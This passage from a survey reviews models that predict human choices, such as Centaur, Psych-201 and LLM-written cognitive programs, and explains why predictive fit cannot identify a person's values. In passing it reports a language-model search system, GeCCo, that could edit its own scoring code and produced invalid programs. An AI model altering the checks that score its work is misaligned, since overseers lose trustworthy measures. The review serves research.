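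A person's earlier responses can help predict their next choice by revealing their preferences or their habits, and the difference matters to a preference learner. Someone who has taken the sure amount ten times in a row may dislike risk, or may just keep pressing the same key. If the sure amount moves to the other key, the two explanations predict different choices. An average log loss doesn't show how much of Centaur's advantage comes from people's stable preferences and how much from their habits.

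### Changed stories, structures and subjects

A model that only memorised its training experiments would fail on new ones. Binz and colleagues therefore tested Centaur on three increasingly unfamiliar tasks:

| Change | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

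In the "two-step task", people choose a spaceship that takes them to one of two planets, then ask an alien there for treasure. Psychologists use the task to find out whether people plan ahead or just repeat whatever worked last time. The new version has the same structure but a cover story about magic carpets, which appear nowhere in Psych-101.

In the second test, people learned by trial and error which of three options gave the highest rewards. Psych-101 contains similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The task-specific model had parameters fitted to a two-option task, and it scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 that guessing would give. Centaur's large lead therefore reflects the poor performance of the task-specific model as much as Centaur's ability to generalise.

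In the third test, people answered questions based on the American law school admission test. Psych-101 has no experiments on logical reasoning, and no task-specific model made sense as a comparison.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur and Llama on six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur clearly beat Llama in five of them. In the sixth, a long sequential decision task, the difference was not significant (p = 0.144).

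*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's and language models' answers to moral scenarios before and after small changes in wording, and found that the models' answers did not consistently stay close to people's. Centaur and Llama did match people better than the two OpenAI models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

### Altered instructions

If Centaur relies on the instructions to work out what people will do, changing the instructions should change its predictions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had beaten task-specific models by the most. They altered the transcripts in three ways:

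- They removed the instructions but kept the descriptions of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's responses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still beat the task-specific models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the responses. It predicted better with the original transcripts in every comparison, so the context matters. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the responses and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

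The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because the task-specific models are weak baselines. In one of the four tasks, where people decide whether to plant a tree in a garden, the task-specific model's log loss was 0.91, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option a 50% chance.

The instruction to output J is also a strange test of a model that predicts people. The participants never saw it, and their responses in the transcript soon show that they aren't following it, so a good predictor should learn to disregard it. A fairer test would give real people the altered instructions and check whether Centaur's predictions change in the same way as their behaviour.

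### Simulating a whole session

Centaur's developers also propose using it to simulate participants, for instance to test an experiment before recruiting anyone. A simulator has to generate every response itself, so its errors can build up like those of the cloned drivers.

For example, suppose a person keeps choosing the option that pays more often, and switches a few trials after the odds reverse. A rule that predicts the person will repeat their last choice will be right on almost every trial. But if the rule is run on its own previous choices instead of the person's, it will mostly keep picking the same option after the reversal.

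Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found something similar in Centaur. In their version of this task, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when the two models made their own choices, Llama's response to the reversal was closer to the learner's, and in some runs Centaur never adapted.

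Centaur made far more mistakes than people do on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. The test requires discovering a hidden rule and noticing when it changes. A task-specific model predicted and simulated people's behaviour better than Centaur did.

The two groups disagree about the "horizon task", in which people have either one or six free choices between two options. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur picked the better option on each trial, and found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Both findings could be right, since a simulator can match people's average reward without making the same choices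 on the same trials.

These failures bear on prediction, because they show that good one-step forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts of a whole sequence.

### Prediction without a theory

Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks basic limits of the human mind. Critics point to memory and reaction times far beyond any person's. Centaur can process a transcript of roughly 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, so nothing in its design makes it forget a long list as a person would. Any reaction time it produces is generated as text and is unrelated to how long the model took.

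Binz and colleagues found that people tended to respond more slowly when Centaur spread its probability more evenly over the possible responses. A statistical model based on this spread explained 87% of the variation in log response times, compared with 77% when the spread came from the task-specific models. So Centaur's probabilities help predict which decisions take people longer, even though Centaur doesn't reproduce the process that takes the time.

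Superhuman memory is a problem for prediction when an experiment goes beyond the range of the training data. The other main objection from Bowers and colleagues, which concerns only explanation, is that even if Centaur behaved like a person in every test, psychologists might learn nothing about why people behave as they do.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that its developers toned down their original claim to have a unified model of cognition before publication. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs only one task in all 160 experiments, continuing a text. The paper accepts that Centaur's predictions may become increasingly accurate, as long as the behaviour can be adequately described in words.

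In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave general language models background information about the two-step task without training them on people's choices. The models' fit to human behaviour came close to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If such different systems can fit the same behaviour, a good fit is weak evidence that any of them works as people do.

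A forecaster can predict choices without explaining them, but a preference learner has more need of an explanation. Someone who stops choosing a good option may have changed their mind about it or forgotten that it was good, and only the change of mind is evidence about their values.

### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. The dataset contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, covers more countries and age groups than Psych-101, and often includes information about each participant.

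They used it to compare "base" language models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. This further training, called post-training, made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images.

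These effects are small, but the one for instruction-following grew across successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people. Overconfidence in one response may explain part of the post-trained models' worse predictions, but not all, because these models also picked people's actual responses less often.

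Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found an important exception. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions, and counted which member of each pair gave predictions that correlated better with people's choices:

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
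| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Gambles described in words | 28 | 62 |

Even in the multi-round bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, the post-trained models did better in the first round. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes predictions towards what people ought to do. This helps when people choose roughly as standard theory recommends, but hurts once they start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves.

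Another possibility is that base models are better at continuing any pattern in a person's earlier responses. That would also fit the results on Psych-201, whose transcripts contain such responses.

The choice of measure may also matter, because correlation doesn't detect predictions that are too extreme. For example, predictions of 10% and 90% correlate perfectly with true choice rates of 40% and 60%. A learner that used those predictions as probabilities would draw conclusions that are much too strong. So the post-trained models' wins on one-shot games and gambles don't show that a learner can use their probabilities without adjustment.

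Centaur is also a post-trained model, but its extra training used human behaviour. This training improved its predictions on Psych-201 tasks that were new to it by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This result is the closest Centaur's developers have come to answering the criticism that it only fits familiar tasks, but it doesn't address the criticism that Centaur depends on earlier responses.

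Binz and colleagues also tested whether language models predict individuals better when given details such as each person's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. These details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This result casts doubt on a proposal in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) to have models like Centaur simulate particular kinds of people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits.

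### Uses for a preference learner

Centaur can serve as a benchmark for the learner's observation model. If Centaur predicts a person's choices much better from the same transcript, the observation model is missing something predictable. The developer should first check whether a simple tendency to repeat choices explains the difference, and also compare the two models on problems without history. For choices between gambles without history, BEAST-GB is probably a better benchmark than Centaur.

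Centaur can also simulate choices for testing a learner, subject to the problems that Namazova and colleagues found. But such a test can't show whether the learner has inferred the right values. If the simulated people follow prospect theory with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, the developer can check whether the learner recovers 2.25. Centaur has no such number to recover, so the developer can only check how well the learner predicts further choices.

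A learner can't use Centaur directly as its observation model, for the same reason it can't use the unconstrained network for gambles. A developer could write a hypothesis about the person's values into the transcript, such as that the person hates losing money. But Centaur's training doesn't tie that phrase to a particular strength of loss aversion, and the model's prediction might change if the same hypothesis were worded differently.

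## Automated search for readable theories of choice

BEAST-GB predicts the choices in choices13k almost as well as possible, but nobody can interpret its many small decision trees as a theory of choice, and it has no term for a person's values. A preference learner needs a model that has such a term and predicts almost as well. The mixture of theories for gambles and ElementaryNet for games partly meet this need, but people designed their structure by hand. Several research groups now automate part of this design work.

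### Errors that a theory could avoid

In a large dataset, the problems where a theory's predictions are furthest from the data mostly reflect noise, which makes them less useful for improving the theory. With 16 people per problem and true choice rates near one half, sampling noise adds about 0.0156 to the average squared gap between prediction and data, while an error of 5 percentage points in the theory's prediction on every problem adds only 0.0025.

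Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed comparing a theory's predictions with those of a flexible neural network instead of with the observed choices. The analyst trains the network on those choices, lists the problems where it disagrees most with the theory, and looks for a pattern in them. The analyst then adds that pattern to the theory and repeats the process until the theory predicts about as well as the network.

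They tried this on 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their starting theory gives each kind of character a utility and adds up the utilities on each side. It subtracts a penalty from the total for a side that is crossing illegally, or that the car could save only by swerving. The Boltzmann rule then turns the totals into the probability that a respondent chooses to save each side.

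The largest gap between the theory and the data came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. Sampling error can't explain the difference, so the 99.4% is probably a recording error. The theory predicted 12% and the network 17%, so an analyst who compared the theory with the network instead of the data would not have wasted time on this case.

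The largest gaps between the theory's predictions and the network's were more useful. They came from dilemmas in which the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of these, the theory predicted that 70% of people would let the person die, but only 30% did, and the network predicted 27%. In the theory, the two penalties outweighed the difference in utility between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans over animals, and added others in later rounds.

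After four rounds, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. A learner could still estimate utilities from the amended theory, but the theory had become a long list of principles, some combining three features of a dilemma.

The method also needs a network whose errors differ from the theory's. If both make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. This could happen if someone tried to improve BEAST by comparing it with a network pretrained on BEAST.

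The approach has since spread to other tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses a network trained on 82.8 million four-in-a-row moves to find errors in a model of how players search ahead.

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the search for patterns. They used Centaur as the flexible predictor and gave a language model the theory's code, along with the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the theory did. The language model then rewrote the code.

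They tested this on judgments about which of two products is better, based on approvals from four experts with reliabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Suppose the most reliable expert approves only product A and the other three approve only product B. Someone who adds up the reliabilities prefers B, by 2.1 to 0.9, while someone who follows the most reliable expert prefers A. One of the best programs gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, so it could represent both kinds of people and those in between.

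After five rounds, the programs had an average AIC of 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). The best program reached 71.7, but it was the best of 30 runs, so its small lead is weak evidence that it predicts better than Centaur. Centaur also relies on earlier responses, so it may predict better than the theory because someone keeps pressing the same key. The language model may then try to explain the difference using the experts' ratings, even though they didn't cause it.

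### Networks with one to four units

A second approach makes the flexible predictor itself small enough to understand. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar studied tasks in which animals or people repeatedly choose between options whose chances of reward change. A recurrent network updates a few internal numbers after each choice and reward, and uses them to predict the next choice. The smallest networks had one to four of these numbers, called units.

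With one unit, a single graph can show everything the network has learned. Let L be the log-odds of choosing A over B. A simple learning rule changes it after each trial by

ΔL = α(L\* − L)

where α is the learning rate and L\* is the level that the latest choice and reward push it towards. With an α of 0.2 and an L\* of 3, L rises by 0.6 if it starts at 0, and by 0.2 if it starts at 2. Plotting ΔL against L gives a straight line for each combination of choice and reward. If the network's line bends, the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is. Ji-An and colleagues found such variable learning rates, as well as a tendency to repeat choices that depended on the current state.

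They compared the networks with more than 30 established models on held-out trials. Networks with two units best predicted monkeys' choices in one task, and networks with four units best predicted mice's choices in another. In simulations, the number of units in the best network matched the number of changing variables in the model that generated the choices, so the method can recover how many such variables a known strategy has.

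Human choices were harder to predict with small networks. In three tasks with 3,889 participants in total, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best, but the behaviour of a 20-unit network is too complex to plot on one graph. Networks with two to four units still beat the established models with the same number of changing variables.

Small networks also need between 500 and 3,000 trials from each individual before they beat the established models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this by training a large network on data from all individuals, then training a small network to copy its predictions for one individual. For one mouse, this cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350, which is still more than the roughly 100 choices each participant made in choices13k.

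These networks are also hard to use for preference learning because they take the reward as an input. They describe how someone responds to a reward the experimenter has defined, but a preference learner has to infer what the person finds rewarding.

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) presents a compact model that predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. But a network can be small and accurate without being readable, because good predictions alone don't show what it has learned.

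### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write theories from scratch, as short programs that turn a person's history into choice probabilities. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a system called DisCo that works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and some of the best programs so far, and writes a new one.
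2. A validator rejects programs that use the choice they should predict, look at future trials, or give different answers to the same input.
3. An optimiser fits the program's parameters to the first half of each person's trials. The system scores the program on the second half with BIC, which adds a penalty for each parameter.
4. From time to time, the language model simplifies programs whose parameters duplicate each other or hardly vary between people.

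DisCo wrote 200 programs per run. The table shows the average BIC on new participants over five runs, with lower scores being better.

| Task | Established model | DisCo, starting from that model | DisCo, starting from a minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

Starting from the established model helped the search in the planning task but hindered it in the other two, so the search's results depend on the assumptions it starts with.

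The validator matters because invalid programs can score well. When the search started from a simple planning model and ran without the validator or the simplification step, the average BIC fell to 158. But 17.8% of the accepted programs produced inconsistent outputs, and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting as an input.

GeCCo, an earlier system from 2025, produced a valid final program in only three of five runs on each task. It lets the language model edit the code that calculates the score, and some of its programs gave choice probabilities that didn't add up to one. In DisCo, the language model can't change that calculation.

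In the learning task, the established model assumes that people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. DisCo's best program has a single learning rate, but the values of unchosen options fade over time. A preference learner using the established model would attribute some behaviour to sensitivity to bad outcomes, whereas one using DisCo's program would attribute it to forgetting. DisCo's program also predicts that the longer people leave an option alone, the slower they will be to return to it, which can be tested.

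For gambles, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, searched for formulas instead of full programs. Their system changes and recombines formulas at random, keeps those with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity, and has a language model improve them and suggest new ones. On choices13k, it rediscovered several familiar theories:

| Formula | Complexity | MSE | Majority choices predicted |
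|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted difference in expected value | 10 | 0.0256 | 77.2% |
| With power utilities | 14 | 0.0221 | 81.3% |
| With power utilities and distorted probabilities | 18 | 0.0208 | 82.0% |
| Prospect theory with a more elaborate weighting curve | 30 | 0.0200 | 82.4% |
| Similar values, but different parameters depending on which gamble is ahead | 38 | 0.0190 | 81.1% |

These errors are close to those of neural expected utility and neural prospect theory, so a short formula can replace a learned curve with little loss of accuracy. But they are far above the errors of the mixture of theories (0.0114) and BEAST-GB (0.0084). The operations available to the search allowed formulas in which noise depends on the spread of payoffs, but none of the best formulas it found were of this kind.

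A search can also start with variables from existing theories. *OptScientist* (2026) gave its search on CPC18 variables such as the payoffs people had received and those they had missed. The search selected the difference between an option's payoff and what the alternative would have paid, which fits the earlier evidence that feedback about both options changes people's choices.

A simpler program may be more worth studying than the most accurate one. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, to model play in a repeated game. The researchers analysed the simplest programs that fitted well, rather than the best-fitting ones, and treated them as hypotheses about how people play.

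### Learning the parts of an existing theory

If a theory already has a sensible structure, a researcher can keep that structure and learn only the theory's parts from data. This is difficult with BEAST, which simulates choices, because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every simulated choice the same. The gradient is then zero, so gradient descent can't adjust the parameter. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, rewrote BEAST as a smooth function called AS-BEAST and learned its parameters from a large public dataset.

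A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose that someone imagines one outcome per option in the choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, with noise that has a standard deviation of 3.5. Averaging over all the outcomes the person might imagine gives

P(sure 3) = 0.45 + 0.19b

where b is the probability of using one of BEAST's three biased tools. At a typical b of 0.57, the person takes the sure amount 56% of the time, and raising b by 0.1 adds about 2 percentage points. Gradient descent can now adjust b, which keeps its original meaning.

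That meaning concerns how someone imagines outcomes, and BEAST itself counts money at face value. A learner could still use such a model by treating the payoffs as unknown. For example, it could estimate how much someone values a holiday while the sampling tools account for apparent caution.

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) let the data change the theory's structure as well. They train a network to imitate a Bayesian model, using examples the model generates, and then train it further on human responses. Bourgin and colleagues had done much the same with BEAST.

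In one of the four tasks, people see a few numbers from an unknown rule and judge which other numbers fit it. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" and 0.05 to "even numbers". After the network is trained on people's judgments, its predictions correspond to a probability of 0.46 for "even numbers", so people apparently prefer the simpler rule.

This network had a log-likelihood of −28,158 on held-out answers, compared with −31,333 for the Bayesian model and −31,465 for a network trained only on human answers. A second Bayesian model, with more than 500,000 adjustable parameters, reached −28,737. That is about 82% of the network's improvement over the first Bayesian model, so most of the gain didn't require abandoning the Bayesian structure. But neither the network nor the larger Bayesian model is easy to interpret. Lake and colleagues had to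 approximate the network's predictions with a few simple rules to find out what it had learned.

A developer could use the same two stages to build an observation model. In the first stage, the network would train on simulated people whose values are known, so it could take those values as an input. The second stage would be riskier because nobody knows the real participants' values, so training could improve the predictions while changing what the value input means.

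### How few rules organise the choices

All these searches assume that a short theory exists to be found. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, tested how far a few simple rules can account for each person's choices. The library has eight rules, two of which always choose the left or the right option. In the choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the other rules include:

- Most likely payoff, which favours the gamble, because 4 is its most likely outcome.
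- Salience, which looks at the payoffs with the greatest contrast (3 against 0) and favours the sure 3.
- Regret, which also favours the sure 3, because the person could miss out on at most 1 by taking it, but on 3 by gambling.

Seror's method assigns each of a person's choices to a rule that would have recommended it, and makes the choices as concentrated across rules as possible. To measure concentration, it squares the share of choices assigned to each rule and adds up the squares. A person whose choices split 70 to 30 between two rules scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

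Together, the left and right rules can always account for every choice, so the score has a floor. Across 686 people in CPC18, the average floor was 0.517 and the average score was 0.545, an excess of only 0.028 on a scale that goes up to 1. In people whose data were not used to select the rules, salience alone accounted for about 40% of this excess. Adding the most likely payoff raised the share to 71%, and adding regret raised it to 82%.

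Seror checked whether ordinary models produce the same pattern by fitting CPT to each person and simulating 500 sets of choices. At the 5% significance level, 61.5% of people made more concentrated choices than CPT would generate, and 52.9% made more concentrated choices than BEAST would.

These percentages make the effect look stronger than it is. Even in the quarter of people with the least excess, who had essentially none, 50.3% exceeded the CPT benchmark. Their choices differed from the simulations for reasons that had little to do with salience or regret. One possible cause is habit, which the simulations leave out. When Seror also varied which problems appeared in the simulations, the share that exceeded the benchmark fell to 22.7%.

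The result also depends on the dataset. The excess was only 0.006 in CPC15, and 0.015 in an experiment with 139 people and no feedback. In that experiment, just 1.4% of people exceeded a model that let each person judge outcomes from a different reference point. The evidence for a small set of rules is therefore modest, and Seror cautions that a rule that can account for someone's choices may not be the one they used.

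### Judging a discovered theory

Because an automated search tries hundreds of theories, some will fit the data by luck, so the best test is a new experiment. Agrawal and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments after their search. In the first, people saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans over dogs, as the theory predicted. In the second, which tested whether people excuse children for crossing illegally, 10 of 12 predictions held. In the third, which covered cases where it was unclear who was crossing legally, all eight predictions held.

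Data from another laboratory provide a similar test. Lake and colleagues tuned a network on one study of category learning and tested it on another that began six years later. Its improvement was 88% as large as that of a network tuned on the second study itself. DisCo's test was easier because its new participants came from the same experiments as the participants used in the search.

Repeating the search should also produce a similar theory. Five DisCo runs that started from the simpler planning model ended with BICs between 218 and 224, but programs with similar BICs can work differently. A better check is whether each person's parameter values are similar across runs.

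A parameter may not measure what its label suggests. Kwon and colleagues compared their parameters with outside measures. In the three runs they show with the validator on, the weight on planning ahead fell with age and rose with IQ, consistent with earlier research, although the correlations were no larger than 0.23. The parameter for consistent choice also rose with IQ. In one run without the validator, the program had a much better BIC, but its parameter for consistent choice was negatively correlated with IQ.

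The power-utility formula that Hong, Fan and Wang found has a similar problem. It looks like expected utility but uses different exponents for gambles A and B. Taken literally, it implies that a dollar's value depends on which gamble offers it, so a learner can't treat either exponent as a measure of the person's attitude to money.

Labels written by a language model need even more caution. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a model to reason in words about people's choices in choices13k, and counted the mechanisms that appeared in its reasoning. Prospect theory came up in 113 problems and expected utility theory in 19. These counts show which explanations were useful to the model, but they don't give a learner the probability of any choice.

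An experiment can test a parameter's label directly by changing one thing at a time. If a parameter measures noise, time pressure should change it without changing the utility curve. Changing a prize's cash value should change a parameter that measures how much someone wants the prize, without changing the noise.

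## Why models that predict equally well can imply different values

The obvious observation model for a preference learner is whichever model predicts choices best. The argument for using it has three premises:

1. The learner infers values by inverting the probability of each choice given those values.
2. The closer that probability is to the truth, the better the inference.
3. Predictive benchmarks measure how close it is.

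The weak point is the claim about benchmarks. The learner inverts P(choice | problem, values), but nobody can observe a person's values. A benchmark can therefore only score P(choice | problem), after the analyst has fitted whatever the model calls values to the data. If two models give the same probability to every choice, they get the same score on any dataset, even if they attribute different values to the person. (When models do differ in their predictions, a small error in the probabilities can still cause a large error in the inferred values.)

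### What a lottery ticket is worth

Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure $5.50 and a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. The ticket's expected value is only $1.

Suppose a person values a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 at about $5.50. Prospect theory can explain this with probability weighting. If every dollar is worth the same and the weighting function has its 1992 parameter for gains, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%. Expected utility can explain it too, with u(x) = x^1.59. The person then weighs the odds correctly, but each extra dollar is worth more than the one before. The sure amount with the same utility as the ticket is 100 × 0.01^(1/1.59), which is also about $5.50.

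Other tickets separate the two theories:

| Chance of winning 100 | Sure equivalent with probability weighting | Sure equivalent with u(x) = x^1.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 42 | 65 |
| 90% | 71 | 94 |

Choosing a sure 50 over a 50% chance of 100 fits the weighting account but not the other one. Predictive tests are a good way to settle questions like this.

But suppose further choices all fit the weighting function. The person may know that the chance is 1% but give it more weight, perhaps because they enjoy the hope of winning. Or they may want as much money as possible on average, but misjudge a 1% chance as 5.5%. Both explanations give the ticket the same value at the moment of choice. They also agree on gambles with more outcomes, if the misjudgement applies to the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. So no choice between gambles can show which explanation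 is right. Bets on how often such tickets win wouldn't help either, because the same weighting would affect those bets.

An assistant that buys tickets for this person needs to know which reading is right. It should be willing to pay 5 dollars for the ticket if the person cares about small chances, but no more than 1 dollar if the person misjudges them.

At a price of $3, buying the ticket gains about $2.50 if the person cares about small chances and loses $2 if they misjudge them. The assistant should therefore buy if it gives the first reading a probability above about 44%. Every choice is equally likely under both readings, so watching more choices will never move that probability from the value the developer set.

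### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

Even if the learner knows the policy π perfectly, so that lack of data is not the problem, every possible reward function fits π with some planner. One planner is enough to prove this, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π fits them all.

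Here are three explanations of everything the ticket buyer does:

- They want nothing at all, and simply act as they do.
- They want only to act exactly as they do, and they succeed every time.
- They want to avoid acting as they do, and always pick the worst action by that standard.

All three explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but a learner that acted on the wrong one could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, which is how far the learner's actions fall short of the best possible actions under the true reward function. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

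The planner problem differs from two more familiar ambiguities in reward learning. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best action unchanged. Several reward functions can also make the same action optimal in one environment, but watching an optimal person in enough other environments can narrow them down. More environments don't solve the planner problem, because a planner that ignores rewards can match the person's behaviour in those environments too.

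### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The three explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a learner could choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function, meaning the pair that the shortest computer program can describe.

A program that contains any correct pair of planner and reward function can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The shortest program for the policy alone is therefore not much longer than the program for the pair. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three contrived explanations, so these are among the simplest available. It also takes only a few lines to reverse the sign of the rewards and make the planner pursue the opposite of its input. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour but implies that the person wants the opposite of what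 they do want.

A difference of a few lines of code may still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. Ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But which explanation is shorter can depend on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate. This is the weaker part of their case, since a complicated explanation might still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour.

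In the lottery ticket example, simplicity hardly helps us choose between the two readings, because both use the same weighting function. They differ only in whether that function is part of the person's values or part of their judgement of the odds.

### Assumptions and evidence from outside the choices

People constantly infer each other's wishes and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake. One such assumption would be that misweighting stated odds is always a mistake. With that assumption, the assistant would refuse to pay more than 1 dollar for the ticket.

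Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how many such assumptions a learner would need. In the optimistic one, developers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the learner can then make sense of the psychology literature and everything else people have written about their motives. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate, so the learner would classify the labelled examples correctly but make serious mistakes elsewhere. Armstrong thinks that the anchoring bias, for example, is formally very close to a matter of taste.

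Another approach is to look at how the person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. Alice has a very strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. These goals are opposites, but either would lead her to call. If we could see that she used the cards to estimate her chance of winning and would have folded if it were below one half, we would conclude that she wants the money.

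That works only if we know which part of her thinking represents the chance of winning. Automatically discovered theories raise the same difficulty, because their parameters may not measure what their labels suggest.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested using what people approve of as another source of evidence. A gap between what people do and what they approve of may reveal a bias. For example, people discount the future more in what they do than in what they say they prefer. The comparison can't reveal biases that affect approval and action equally.

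Developers can also restrict the planners that the learner considers. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows for someone who consistently pursues the opposite of their goals, so the researchers also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

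Knowing the person's goal in one task could settle the ticket question. Suppose the same person buys tickets for a charity that wants only the highest average return, and sincerely tries to achieve it. If they still value a 1% chance of $100 at $5.50, they are probably misjudging the odds. If they value it at $1 for the charity but $5.50 for themselves, they probably care about small chances. This inference holds only if they judge odds the same way for the charity as for themselves.

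Learning the planner is hard in practice. In simulated navigation tasks, Shah and colleagues found that it could work better than assuming the wrong planner. But they had to represent the planner with a neural network, and the network's approximation errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

### Preference, attention and defaults

Developers often train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They usually fit a Boltzmann model to these judgments. Under this model, a nearly even split implies that the answers are about equally good. But people may also split evenly because they miss an important difference, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer.

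Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j as

log-odds = η + β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

R is the value people would assign after considering everything relevant. β is how much attention they give to the difference in R between two options, and it can vary from pair to pair. η is a default, such as a tendency to choose the first answer or a familiar format.

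Xing proved that comparisons alone can't separate the three. Take any values and any levels of attention, then set each η to whatever is left over:

η = observed log-odds − β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

The result fits every choice rate exactly. Even if we rule out defaults, many different values fit, because the choice rates depend only on the product of β and the difference in value, as with easy and hard games. For example, if 55% of people choose one of two answers, the answers may differ in value by 0.2 with a β of 1, or by 4 with a β of 0.05.

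Differences in attention can also make a Boltzmann model rank answers incorrectly. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and people compare each pair equally often. With one of the settings Xing considers, the numbers are:

| Comparison | Attention (β) | Actual choice rate | Rate in the fitted Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|---|
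| A over B | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 2 | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, most people choose the better answer, but the fitted model ranks B above A. B scores higher because its advantage over C is much easier to see, even though its flaws are no smaller than A's.

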